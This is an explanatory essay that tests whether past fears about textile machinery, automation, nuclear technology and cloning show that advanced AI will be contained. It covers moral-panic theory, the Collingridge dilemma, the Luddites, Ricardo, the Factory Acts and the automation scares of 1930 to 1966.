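# Past fears of machines, nuclear technology and cloning as guides to whether advanced AI will be contained

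## The argument from past technologies and what it has to show

People often answer warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with the argument from past technologies. They point out that textile machinery, factory automation, the atomic bomb, nuclear power, gene splicing (joining DNA from different organisms in the laboratory) and human cloning also caused alarm. They say that rules followed and the worst did not happen, and conclude that the same will be true of AI. Some of the warnings they are answering concern lost jobs or disinformation, while others concern engineered weapons or machines that escape human control.

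Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a short version of this argument in his July 2023 post *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, which GeekWire excerpted. He wrote that major innovations had brought new threats before and that people had managed them. After the first car crash, for example, people kept the car and adopted speed limits, safety standards, licences and drunk-driving laws. Gates concluded that this record is the best reason to think people can manage AI as well.

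Written out in steps, the argument looks something like this:

1. People feared that a certain technology would bring disaster.
2. Governments or scientists made rules for it.
3. The disaster did not happen.
4. AI resembles that technology in the respects that matter.
5. So AI will not bring the disaster that people now fear.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about history and need checking case by case, since some feared harms did happen, such as the 1986 reactor meltdown at Chernobyl. Step 4 is harder to check because nobody can say which respects matter without knowing why the disaster did not happen, and the argument in this form leaves that out. Gates has since dropped step 4, at least for jobs. Gates (2026), in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, argues that earlier transitions took generations and created work that needed human thinking, which AI may replace.

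### Two inferences inside one argument

Two explanations of the missing disaster are in circulation, and each supports a different inference about AI.

The exaggeration inference is that past dangers were never large and people overrated them, so they are probably overrating the danger of AI too. Early railways are a favourite example. Onusseit (2023), in *Demonized inventions*, recounts that when trains ran at up to 30 kilometres per hour, Germans spoke of a "railway sickness" that they blamed on the speed and the shaking. Helmuth Trischler, head of research at the Deutsches Museum in Munich, told her that such fears often turn out not to have materialised. Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, generalise the pattern into a "tech panic cycle" and ask lawmakers to hold off on rules aimed at generative AI.

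The containment inference is that past technologies could have done great harm but people brought them under control, so they will also control advanced AI. Gates's example of cars fits this inference because nobody thinks the fear of car crashes was silly.

Human cloning cannot show both that the alarm was exaggerated and that bans work. American senators introduced bills against it in 1998, other countries passed bans, and nobody has yet produced a verified human clone. If no competent laboratory would have tried even without a ban, the alarm was exaggerated and the bans prevented nothing, so the case is no evidence that bans work. If some clinic would have gone ahead within a few years had the law allowed it, the bans worked and the people who raised the alarm were right. These readings cannot both be true because they depend on different accounts of what would have happened without the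 bans.

A single case can be divided, because most technologies attract several fears at once, some unfounded and some justified. A single fear can also be divided, if it was twice as large as the danger and rules dealt with the half that was real. But each feared event, or each part of one, can be counted only once, either as an unfounded fear or as a real danger.

The choice between the readings affects what people do next. Grady and Castro want lawmakers to wait, while Gates, in the 2023 post, wanted governments to adapt old laws and adopt new ones. If past dangers were contained because people took them seriously and worked on them, that success is a poor reason to relax now. Citing it as a reason to relax combines the evidence for one reading with the conclusion of the other.

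A defender might reply that it doesn't matter whether the danger was overblown or people dealt with it, because disaster was avoided either way and a forecast requires nothing more. This reply is coherent and probably close to what many people have in mind, but it reduces the argument to a count of outcomes, with no account of what produced them. The count also depends on which cases are included. Grady and Castro's cases are printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures. These seem a fair comparison for the worry that AI will devalue music, but a bad one for the worry that it will help somebody make a pathogen. There is also a selection effect, meaning that some cases are more likely than others to enter the list, because a disaster that ended civilisation would leave nobody to record it.

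### Moral panic and technopanic

The vocabulary of the exaggeration inference comes largely from sociology. A moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to the threat, spread by the press, campaigners and officials. The classic account is *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), by the sociologist Stanley Cohen, who studied the British reaction to the Mods and the Rockers, two youth groups of the 1960s. Cohen described a sequence in which a condition, episode or group comes to look like a threat to a society's values, and the mass media present it in stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians rally to defend those values, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and cures. The trouble then fades or gets worse, and the panic sometimes leads to lasting changes in law.

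*On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) sets out the standard textbook test for a moral panic, which has five parts: concern, hostility towards a culprit, broad consensus, alarm out of proportion to the threat, and volatility, meaning that the alarm flares up and can die down just as fast. Garland adds two features that he thinks the textbook missed. The reaction has a moral side, with much soul-searching, and people treat the trouble as a symptom of wider decay.

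In his introduction to the third edition, thirty years after the first, Cohen wrote that calling something a moral panic implies that people have exaggerated its extent or importance, compared with either more reliable evidence or more serious problems. It does not imply that the thing is imaginary. Garland's examples differ in how real the danger was. The Mods and Rockers now look innocuous and street robbery much less so, while the British scare over satanic child abuse in the early 1990s seems to have been pure delusion. So a technology can be the subject of a moral panic and still be seriously dangerous.

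Calling an alarm disproportionate also requires an estimate of the threat that does not come from the alarm itself, which is harder to find for AI than for youth gangs. Police figures can provide one for street crime, though Garland warns that the extent of a problem is always open to dispute. No such figures exist for a harm that has never happened. Garland writes that claiming a reaction is merely a moral panic has become "a familiar move" in public argument. When the size of the danger is itself in dispute, that claim assumes what it needs to prove.

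A technopanic is an alarm over a technology. Marwick introduced the term in *To Catch a Predator?* to describe American alarms over online pornography in 1996 and, later, over sexual predators on MySpace, an early social network. Media coverage fed both panics. Both were justified by appeals to harm to children, and both led to legislation to restrict what people could access online. Marwick thought that legislation misguided, but she granted that the panics had roots in legitimate concerns and said that the extent of the harm was not her main subject.

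In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), Adam Thierer, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, quotes Alice Marwick's three marks of a technopanic. It concerns new media, it treats young people's use of them as a pathology, and it leads to attempts to control either young people or the companies that make the media. Thierer extended the term to alarms about privacy and security, and in that wider sense it can also apply to fears about AI. But the pattern he describes comes from dime novels, comic books, films, music and video games, so it is unlikely to be much of a guide to the atomic bomb.

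### Rules before the harm and rules after it

Thierer is really arguing against anticipatory regulation, meaning rules made before the feared harm has occurred. He ties it to the precautionary principle. A Hoover Institution essay that criticizes the principle describes its usual form as the view that governments should restrict actions that raise even conjectural threats of harm. The cloning bills of 1998 are an almost pure example of anticipatory regulation, because there was no known human clone when they were proposed. Senator Ben Nighthorse Campbell's bill, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, would have banned cloning a human being for research, for therapy or to start a pregnancy, with a civil penalty of up to $5,000. Senator Dianne Feinstein's bill, a few days later, would have banned only placing a cloned embryo in a womb, and would have lapsed after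 ten years.

Thierer prefers to let society experiment, learn and adapt, an approach he calls resiliency. There is a decent case for this with the problems he discusses, such as children's safety online, but it assumes that the first harms are small enough to learn from. Car crashes meet that condition because each one harms only a few people, and society can improve the rules afterward. Some people who expect limits on AI are counting on a similar sequence. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* draws on the history of American nuclear power to argue that a major disaster at an AI laboratory would bring heavy restrictions. That is reassuring only if the disaster is small enough for society to recover and impose them.

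David Collingridge, of the University of Aston in England, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard to make rules for a technology either early or late in its life. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to make good rules. By the time the effects are clear, firms and users depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

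The dilemma also makes the historical record harder to interpret. An early rule that works and a false alarm both result in no harm, so they look alike afterwards. A late rule is easier to judge because the injuries prove that the danger was real, though they also prove that nobody contained it in time.

### Four outcomes that all go by the name of containment

To contain a technology, in the strict sense, is to stop people from building it, spreading it or using it in the feared way for as long as the danger lasts. In practice people use the word for four different states of affairs:

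- Nobody ever builds the technology. Human cloning, so far, is the usual example.
- Somebody builds it, but only a few ever hold it, as with nuclear weapons.
- It becomes widespread, but nobody uses it in the feared way. Defenders of gene splicing put their technology here, on the ground that laboratories everywhere practise it and the epidemic that critics feared in the 1970s has not come.
- It becomes widespread, and regulation limits the harm that it does. This is Gates's car.

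These forms of containment require very different things. If the aim is that nobody builds a technology, it fails as soon as one party succeeds in building it. If a few states hold a weapon, the rest of the world still depends on them not to use it. Widespread access without misuse requires that everyone who might do harm either holds back or lacks the competence to do it. Regulation still leaves some harm. People die on the roads every day, and societies accept this because the deaths happen one at a time and the benefits of driving are large.

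Success at one kind of containment is therefore a poor guide to whether another will succeed. Speed limits are no evidence that governments could stop every laboratory in the world from training a particular kind of system. Under the strict definition, regulated cars hardly count as contained unless the original fear was only that nobody would regulate them. Because containment must hold "for as long as the danger lasts" and nuclear weapons still exist, any verdict on them is provisional.

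People who want AI stopped also appeal to precedent, but they tend to pick different outcomes from the list. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the ban on chemical weapons and the nuclear arms treaties in support of a ban on research towards smarter-than-human AI. These precedents are meant to show that governments can ban a dangerous technology without becoming tyrannical. The argument from past technologies depends on the stronger claim that governments will impose limits and that those limits will hold.

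### Five questions for every case

A case can only count for one inference or the other once its history is clear on five points:

1. Who feared what?
2. What happened?
3. Did the rules come before or after the harm?
4. What did the rules change?
5. What else could explain the outcome?

The claim that "people were afraid" is too vague to test, because it matters whether the alarm came from newspapers, workers with wages to lose, or the engineers building the technology. Builders' warnings are better informed, though builders have interests of their own. Some of the alarm about AI does seem to come from the companies building it. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reports Gates's view that these companies are more worried than their public rhetoric can suggest. The historian and philosopher of technology Christian Vater, whom Onusseit also interviewed, separates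 concern, which he thinks is legitimate and necessary, from panic, which he likens to running away uncontrollably. The same technology can provoke both reactions in different people.

A past fear has to be judged by whether the specific thing people feared happened. A machine can enrich a country and still ruin the people who feared it, in which case their fear was accurate.

The effect of the rules is harder to establish than their existence. Garland observes that moral panics can leave behind systems of control that long outlast them. He also warns against attributing to panic what may have been a rational response to a real problem, and concedes that the two are often hard to tell apart. Thierer objects to blaming violent films for violent children merely because the films came first. The same objection applies to crediting a law with the quiet decade that followed it, since the technology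 may have failed to work, cost too much or found no buyers, or the outcome may have been luck.

How much of a past case carries over to AI depends on which of these explanations is right. If high cost or scarce material kept a technology in check, the case is reassuring only to the extent that AI faces the same obstacle. RAND compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and lists physical assets that someone can control among the ways the four differ. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reactors, fuel and centrifuges are hard to move to another country, whereas the digital nature of AI models makes any similar restraint difficult.

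## Textile machinery and the Factory Acts in Britain, 1811 to 1878

The Luddites are probably the best-known people to have feared a machine, and their name is now an insult for anyone who distrusts a new one. They were English textile workers who broke machinery in the hosiery, wool and cotton trades between 1811 and 1817, claiming to follow a General Ludd who seems never to have existed. Their main complaints were about pay and the rules of their trades, although people arguing over later automation scares usually cite them as an example of the mistaken belief that machines destroy work. Workers like them waited decades to share in what the machines produced.

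### What the Luddites broke, and why

Framework knitters, who made stockings on a hand-operated machine called the stocking frame, began breaking frames in Nottinghamshire in March 1811. William Lee had built the first stocking frame in 1589, so the knitters did not fear it as something new. They objected to the practices of certain hosiers, the merchants who rented out frames and bought the finished stockings. Some hosiers had cut the price they paid per piece. Others hired people who had never served an apprenticeship, or used wide frames to make sheets of cloth that workers cut up and sewed into cheap stockings. The knitters tended to break these hosiers' frames and spare those of hosiers who paid the customary price.

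Machinery mattered more in Yorkshire, where skilled men called croppers raised the nap of woollen cloth and sheared it by hand. They broke the gig mills and shearing frames that did the same job with far fewer people. In Lancashire, crowds attacked mills that used power looms. According to *Raging Against the Machine*, a podcast essay by Historical Blindness, these artisans had long worked with similar technology on a smaller scale, and they resented losing their work and their control over how they did it. The essay is popular history, but the choice of targets in Nottinghamshire supports its account.

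Textile workers appealed to Parliament for protection. A statute of 1552 had banned gig mills, and other old laws required apprenticeships in the wool trade. The croppers petitioned Parliament to enforce these laws, but Parliament suspended them in 1803 and repealed them in 1809, two years before the first Luddite attacks. In 1812 the framework knitters backed a bill to outlaw the practices they objected to, which passed the Commons but failed in the Lords. Parliament had thus removed a ban on a machine after more than 250 years, while the workers it protected were asking to keep it, whereas in the argument from past technologies, alarm comes first and rules follow.

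The state answered the attacks with force. The Frame Breaking Act of 1812 made destroying a stocking frame a capital crime; the maximum penalty had been fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords. According to Historical Blindness, the government sent more than 10,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813, after trials by a special court at York, the authorities hanged seventeen men for murdering a mill owner, attacking a mill or raiding houses for arms and money. The hangings settled who would control the machines, but the workers could still have been right about what the machines would do to them.

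### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, came to think that they might be. He added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1821) because he now thought a doctrine he had supported was wrong.

David Ricardo originally thought that machinery benefited every class. If a new machine let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but buyers wanted only twice as many, some stocking makers would lose their jobs. But the capital that had paid them would still exist, he reasoned, its owner would want a return on it, and people's appetite for other goods had no obvious limit. The owner would therefore hire the same number of workers to make something else, and everyone would enjoy cheaper stockings.

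Ricardo now thought he had been wrong to assume that a country's net income (profit and rent) and its gross income (everything it produces, including what supports the workers) must rise together. He used an example to show that they need not. A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessaries, which he uses to pay his workers. In an ordinary year the workers produce goods worth £15,000. He consumes £2,000 as his profit, a return of 10 per cent, and has £13,000 left for next year's wages. Then he sets half of his workers to building a machine.

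| | Ordinary year | Year of building the machine | Each year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| New machinery produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

The capitalist still owns £20,000 and still makes £2,000 a year, but £7,500 that used to pay workers is now invested in a machine, and the people it paid have no work. He will want the machine if it earns him any more than this. If the machine and the remaining workers produce £8,000 a year instead of £7,500, his profit rises by a quarter, to £2,500. Even if he spent all of the extra £500 on hiring, his wage bill would still be less than half of what it was.

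Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harms them "is not founded on prejudice and error". The economist McCulloch, who otherwise followed Ricardo, wrote to him in 1821 that if his new chapter on machinery was right, the laws against the Luddites were a disgrace. In 1830 McCulloch still maintained that better machinery does not tend to reduce the demand for labour and usually increases it.

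The example proves less than McCulloch feared, because it assumes that employers build machines with money that would otherwise have paid wages. Ricardo granted that inventions arrive gradually and are mostly funded from new savings, so they slow the growth of demand for labour more often than they cut it. He also expected cheaper goods to let capitalists save more and eventually hire back some or all of the people they had dismissed, though his example could not show how long the harm would last. He thought no state should discourage machinery, since capital would then move abroad and employ nobody at home. He therefore agreed with the Luddites that machines could hurt workers, but sided with the government in favouring their use.

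### How long workers waited

The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) estimated in *Engels' pause* that real wages in Britain grew more slowly than output per worker for about sixty years. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the average real wage by 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers.

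Allen's explanation, which partly resembles Ricardo's, is that new techniques made capital more valuable and so raised the rate of profit from near 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Capitalists saved and invested much of this profit. Around mid-century the stock of capital caught up with what the new technology required, and from then on wages grew along with productivity. Other historians blame the earlier stagnation of wages on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. If they are right, wages might have stagnated even without machines. Allen replies that his model reproduces both the stagnation and the later growth without these events, which suggests that they were incidental but doesn't show that they had no effect.

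Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes both Allen's figures and his account. Crafts calculates that Allen's method gives a 39 per cent rise in output per worker, and that newer data give about the same. The estimated rise in wages depends on the series used. The 12 per cent figure comes from Charles Feinstein's work, Allen's own price index raises it to 18 per cent, and two rival estimates are 35 and 46.5 per cent. On the highest estimate, wages rose faster than output per worker and there was no pause, but neither Allen nor Crafts finds that series convincing.

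Crafts's more interesting objection is about prices. Workers' share of what they produce depends on their wages relative to the price of what they make, while their standard of living depends on their wages relative to the price of what they buy. If the price of cloth halves while money wages stay the same, the mill must sell twice as much cloth to pay each worker, but a weaver who spends his wages on bread is no better off. Something like this happened in Britain as exported textiles became cheap. Allen, who lacked a good index of output prices, found that labour's share of national income fell from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 44.4 per cent in 1860. Crafts, using an index that appeared later, finds that it rose to 60.2 per cent. In his figures, the share going to profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents. He concludes that economists who want a historical example of machines taking income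 from labour should look elsewhere.

This is a serious objection to the claim that capitalists took the gains, and Crafts is probably right that there was less to take than people imagine. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. But by his own figures, the average worker's purchasing power rose by less than 5 per cent over the same period, and a knitter who was twenty in 1811 would have been nearly fifty before it was even a sixth higher. Crafts calls this a good result for a population growing at more than 1 per cent a year, since growth that fast would once have driven wages down sharply. That seems fair as economic history, though it would have been little comfort to workers at the time.

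### The people whose work the machines took

Averages also conceal what happened to particular trades. Handloom weavers did well at first, because the mechanization of spinning gave them plenty of cheap yarn. Their money wages rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830. The number of weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Because it was still high in 1820, long after wages had peaked, overcrowding may explain part of the fall in pay. But Crafts, who reports these figures, attributes the collapse of the trade to the power loom and calls the effect of mechanization on some workers devastating.

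New work did appear, and the number of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846. These totals are good evidence against the fear that machines would leave the country without jobs, but they don't show whether any weavers moved into these occupations.

Riots by farm labourers offer a clearer test of whether machines caused the anger blamed on them. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive and needed little skill, so women and boys could operate it. From August 1830 labourers rioted across England in the name of Captain Swing, another imaginary leader. There were more than 3,000 incidents by 1832, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

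Poor harvests, the loss of common land and news of revolution in France also contributed to the riots, so the effect of the machines is hard to isolate. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added the machines recorded in official farming surveys, and matched them to riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one.

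That comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers who expected trouble might have avoided buying machines, for example, which would hide some of the effect. So Caprettini and Voth looked for something that affected where machines were used but had no other connection with riots, and chose soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soil, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines. These parishes were as riotous as others before 1830, but calmer from then on. Using only the differences in machinery that soil accounts for, the two economists estimate that one more machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots.

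The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The estimate of about six extra riots per recorded machine is far above the parish average of 0.3 riots, and the simple comparison, with controls, gives fewer than 0.4 extra riots per machine. Much of the gap probably comes from unrecorded machines, since only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters are known to have attacked a thresher had ever advertised one. If the data include about one machine in nine, the estimate would fall to less than one extra riot per actual machine, which is still a large effect for a parish of a few hundred people.

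Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons and labourers had nothing else to live on. They treat these findings as suggestive because they could not apply the soil method to the smaller groups. Even so, the findings are consistent with people rioting over the loss of a particular income, and rioting less when they could replace it.

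### The Factory Acts

Parliament never limited the spread of looms or threshing machines. The Factory Acts, which people cite as the answer to the industrial revolution, dealt with a different harm, the treatment of children and later women in the mills. They count as containment only in the weakest sense, as in Gates's example of cars, where laws regulated how a technology was used but did not stop its spread.

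Children had always worked, on farms and in their parents' trades. The first rural textile mills, which opened from 1769, changed the conditions they worked in. The mills stood beside rivers, far from towns, and their owners had trouble finding workers, so they took pauper children from workhouses as apprentices and gave them food and lodging instead of wages. The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle cites an estimate that apprentices made up a third of the workforce in country mills around 1784, and 80 to 90 per cent in some of them.

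| Act | Whom it covered | Main requirements | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Mainly apprentices in cotton and woollen mills | 12-hour day, no night work, some schooling | Unpaid local visitors |
| 1819 | Children in cotton mills | Minimum age of 9; 12-hour day up to 16 | Local magistrates |
| 1833 | Under-18s in most textile mills | Minimum age of 9; 48-hour week and daily schooling under 13; 12-hour day from 13 to 17 | Four paid inspectors |
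| 1844 | Children and women in textile mills | 6.5 hours' work and 3 hours' school a day for ages 8 to 12; 12-hour day for women; guards on machinery | Paid inspectors |
| 1847 | Women and 13- to 17-year-olds in textile mills | 10-hour day | Paid inspectors |
| 1878 | Factories and workshops in most trades | Minimum age of 10; half-time work up to 13 | Paid inspectors |

The Act of 1802 failed partly because the industry changed. Once steam engines allowed mills to run away from rivers, owners built them in towns and hired children from local families, whom the limits on apprentices' hours did not protect. The Act of 1819 covered those children, but only in cotton mills, and its enforcement depended on local magistrates, who had no staff to visit mills and often moved in the same circles as the owners. There was also no reliable way to prove a child's age, because England did not register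 births nationally until 1837. Tuttle finds it fairly convincing that the laws deterred few employers or families, because the fines were small compared with what a child's work brought in.

The Act of 1833 gave enforcement to inspectors paid by the state. They could enter a mill, question the people in it and impose fines. Employers had to hold a certificate of age for each child and proof that the child had been to school. The inspectors also sent regular reports to the government, which gave Parliament information about the mills when it wrote the later Acts. A law that produces evidence about what it regulates is one way out of the Collingridge dilemma, although this one came more than sixty years after the first mills.

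Evasion continued after inspection began. Four inspectors covered the whole country, and they began to enforce the law only after a factory census in 1835, according to a note in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) by the economic historian Clark Nardinelli. Silk mills, which employed the highest proportion of children, had won an exemption from most child labour rules. After 1847 some employers kept their mills running long hours by using women and teenagers in relays, which made it almost impossible to check how long anyone had worked. Parliament closed most of this loophole in 1850 by fixing when women's and teenagers' working day could begin and end. The Act of 1878 combined the separate factory laws and extended them well beyond textiles.

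### Whether the law reduced child labour

Nardinelli argued that the law did little, because the share of children in textile mills was already falling before anybody enforced a Factory Act and would have kept falling without one. He concluded that new technology reduced employers' demand for children while rising incomes reduced families' need to send them to work (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2023). Steam power is part of the explanation, since he estimated that in 1835 children made up about 14 per cent of workers in steam-powered mills and 21 per cent in water-powered ones. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, agrees on the timing and adds another cause. Adults who had never worked in a factory were not very productive in one, so the first mills relied on children. As the industry grew, experienced adults became available and owners hired them instead.

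If rising prosperity reduced the harms of textile machinery and the Factory Acts confirmed the change, this history gives little reason to expect regulation to control a technology. Prosperity would help with AI only if AI's harms also went away as people got richer.

Whether child labour began to decline before the law could have reduced it depends on which Act counts as the first effective one. Nardinelli and Galbi choose the Act of 1833. Tuttle and Simone Wegge choose the Act of 1847 and say that the number of children at work peaked in the 1830s, in a passage that DBx (2024) presents in *Quotation of the Day* as an example of economic growth reducing child labour before the law did. The decline clearly began before the 1847 Act. But if the 1833 Act was the first effective one, the peak falls in the same decade as the first inspections, and the timing supports neither growth nor the law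 as the cause.

The inspectors recorded 56,000 children under 13 in textile factories in 1835, just before enforcement began, and 33,000 in 1838. The fall may partly reflect undercounting rather than the law's success, because once inspectors could fine mill owners, the owners had a reason to hide children. Nardinelli argued that they had no motive to undercount before the law, because a high number would make Parliament reluctant to interfere.

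*Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) checks the official numbers against the records of two large cotton businesses, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt mills in Derbyshire. It searches the 1851 census for children named in age certificates and school registers, and finds that the census missed a third of the factory children. Correcting for this in cotton alone gives 58,000 children under 13 in textiles in 1851, and applying the same correction to every branch gives 72,000. Both numbers are higher than the inspectors' figure for 1835. The workforce had also grown since then, so children may still have become a smaller share of it, but the steep fall after 1835 seems to be at least partly a fall in reporting.

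This evidence is a problem both for people who credit the law with reducing child labour and for Nardinelli. The two businesses were among the most advanced in the industry, yet children under 13 made up 17.9 per cent of the Strutt workforce in 1838 and 22 per cent in 1841, and their numbers there did not fall permanently until after 1860. New machines removed some children's jobs, but expanding production created others. By 1851 Quarry Bank had no children under 13 in the rooms with its improved spinning frames, while sixteen wound yarn and others worked in carding and on the spinning mules. You and Tertzakian conclude that neither technology nor the early Acts reduced child labour quickly. Their evidence comes from two unusually large firms, which could run schools and organize shifts for children more easily than a small mill could.

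The historian Jane Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, has a different objection to Nardinelli's model, which treats child labour as a sensible choice by families in a market. She doubts that a theory of individual choice describes how young children came to be sent into such workplaces. Her later study of working-class autobiographies found that child labour became more intense between the 1790s and the 1850s. That is hard to reconcile with an early decline driven by rising incomes, especially when incomes were rising as slowly as Allen and Crafts both say.

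A note in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* also suggests that families took the law seriously by the 1870s. The Act of 1874 raised the minimum age from 8 to 10 but exempted children who had already started work. Many parents responded by sending their children to the mills early, and the number of working children jumped that year, contrary to the Act's purpose. Parents would have had little reason to do this if they had expected to be able to ignore the new minimum age.

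In any case, counting child workers is a poor test of laws that mostly regulated hours. Between 1833 and 1874 a cotton mill could legally employ a nine-year-old, but the Acts limited the child's hours and required schooling. On both points the mill records give better evidence that the law worked. In 1851 every child under 13 at Quarry Bank worked half-time for 1s 3d a week, whatever the department, and the mill kept registers of their schooling. The Gregs, who owned the mill, had a reputation for paternalism and might have arranged this without any law. But the limits on the children's day came from the Act of 1844, and few owners seem likely to have halved a child's hours and arranged schooling without an inspector coming to check.

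## Fears of automation and mass unemployment, 1930 to 2026

The Luddites feared for their own trades, but in the twentieth century people began to fear for work in general. Warnings that machines would soon do most work spread around 1930, in the early 1960s and again after 2013. Total employment has so far not permanently collapsed after any of these warnings, although some places and groups of workers lost jobs that were never replaced.

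### Keynes, the Triple Revolution and the commission of 1966

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written early in the Great Depression, the British economist John Maynard Keynes warned of a new disease, "technological unemployment", caused by people finding ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it would be temporary. He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high, and that people might share out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week. He worried more about how people would use their leisure than about how they would support themselves, and he expected the change to come "gradually, not as a catastrophe".

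Keynes was roughly right about living standards but wrong about working hours. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes his error to distribution, saying that hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off took most of the productivity gains from then on.

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a much darker forecast. Its members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. The committee argued that "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, would allow almost unlimited production with less and less labour. It predicted that goods would go unsold, because most people could buy them only with wages, and that a permanent jobless class would form. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent since 1960. By the committee's count, 4.3 million jobs were added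 between 1957 and 1962, but private industry had created only about 200,000 of them through its own efforts. The committee expected no significant growth in private jobs in the coming years.

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution asked for an adequate income for everyone as a right, whether or not they worked, and for large programmes of public works, housing and teacher training. It also wanted the government to use its licensing power to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation. This was the only proposal that came close to containing the technology, and even this committee wanted cybernation to expand.

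The historian Andrew Meade McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, describes an "automation panic" that gripped the American press and public in these years. Congress responded in August 1964 by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which included union leaders, company executives and academics such as the economist Robert Solow. According to Conversable Economist's *Automation and job loss the fears of 1964* (2014), unemployment fell from about 5 per cent when Johnson signed the law to 3.8 per cent when the commission reported in February 1966.

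In its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission rejected both the forecast that paid work would soon become obsolete and the complacent view that technology caused no serious problems. It found that output per hour had grown by 3.2 per cent a year since 1947, up from 2 per cent in the decades before, which was not a revolutionary change. It blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on weak demand. If output per hour rises by 2 per cent a year and the labour force by 1 per cent, the economy must grow by about 3 per cent a year to keep unemployment steady, or slightly less if people work shorter hours. Between 1953 and 1960 the economy grew by only 2.4 per cent a year, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of annual growth would have stopped unemployment from rising.

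After 1960 growth averaged just over 4.5 per cent, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965 while machines went on improving. This counted against the Triple Revolution committee's claim that demand could not be made to grow fast enough. The commission credited tax cuts and other fiscal policies, but its chairman expected the war in Vietnam to reduce unemployment further, so the episode doesn't show how well peacetime policy would have worked alone.

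The commission's proposals had a good deal in common with the committee's. They included:

- public jobs for people who could not find other work, with the government as "employer of last resort"
- a floor under family income
- fourteen years of free public education
- a national computerized system for matching people to jobs
- help with moving for families stranded in declining areas

But the commission did not want to slow technology deliberately. Congress never adopted a general income guarantee or made the government the employer of last resort. American employment kept growing for decades anyway, and limits on machines were not the reason.

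### Why machines did not end work

The labour economist David Autor points out in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that a job consists of many tasks. A machine usually takes over only some of them, which can make a worker more valuable at the rest. His best-known example is cash machines. Their number in the United States roughly quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of bank tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them, helped by deregulation. Tellers also spent more of their time selling services to customers.

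Cheaper output raises employment in an industry only if sales grow by more than output per worker. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a week, and a new machine doubles what each worker can make and lowers the price from £100 to £60. The industry will need more than 100 workers only if people buy more than 2,000 chairs a week at the new price.

| | Before the machine | If sales rise a lot | If sales rise a little |
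|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs made per worker | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Price of a chair | £100 | £60 | £60 |
| Chairs sold per week | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,400 |
| Workers needed | 100 | 125 | 70 |
| Total spent on chairs | £100,000 | £150,000 | £84,000 |

Because each worker makes twice as many chairs, employment rises only if sales more than double. If they rise by 40 per cent, thirty people lose their jobs. But buyers then have £16,000 a week left to spend on other things, and somebody has to make those. Ricardo relied on this effect before he changed his mind. The new jobs may not be nearby, though, and a chair maker may not be able to do them.

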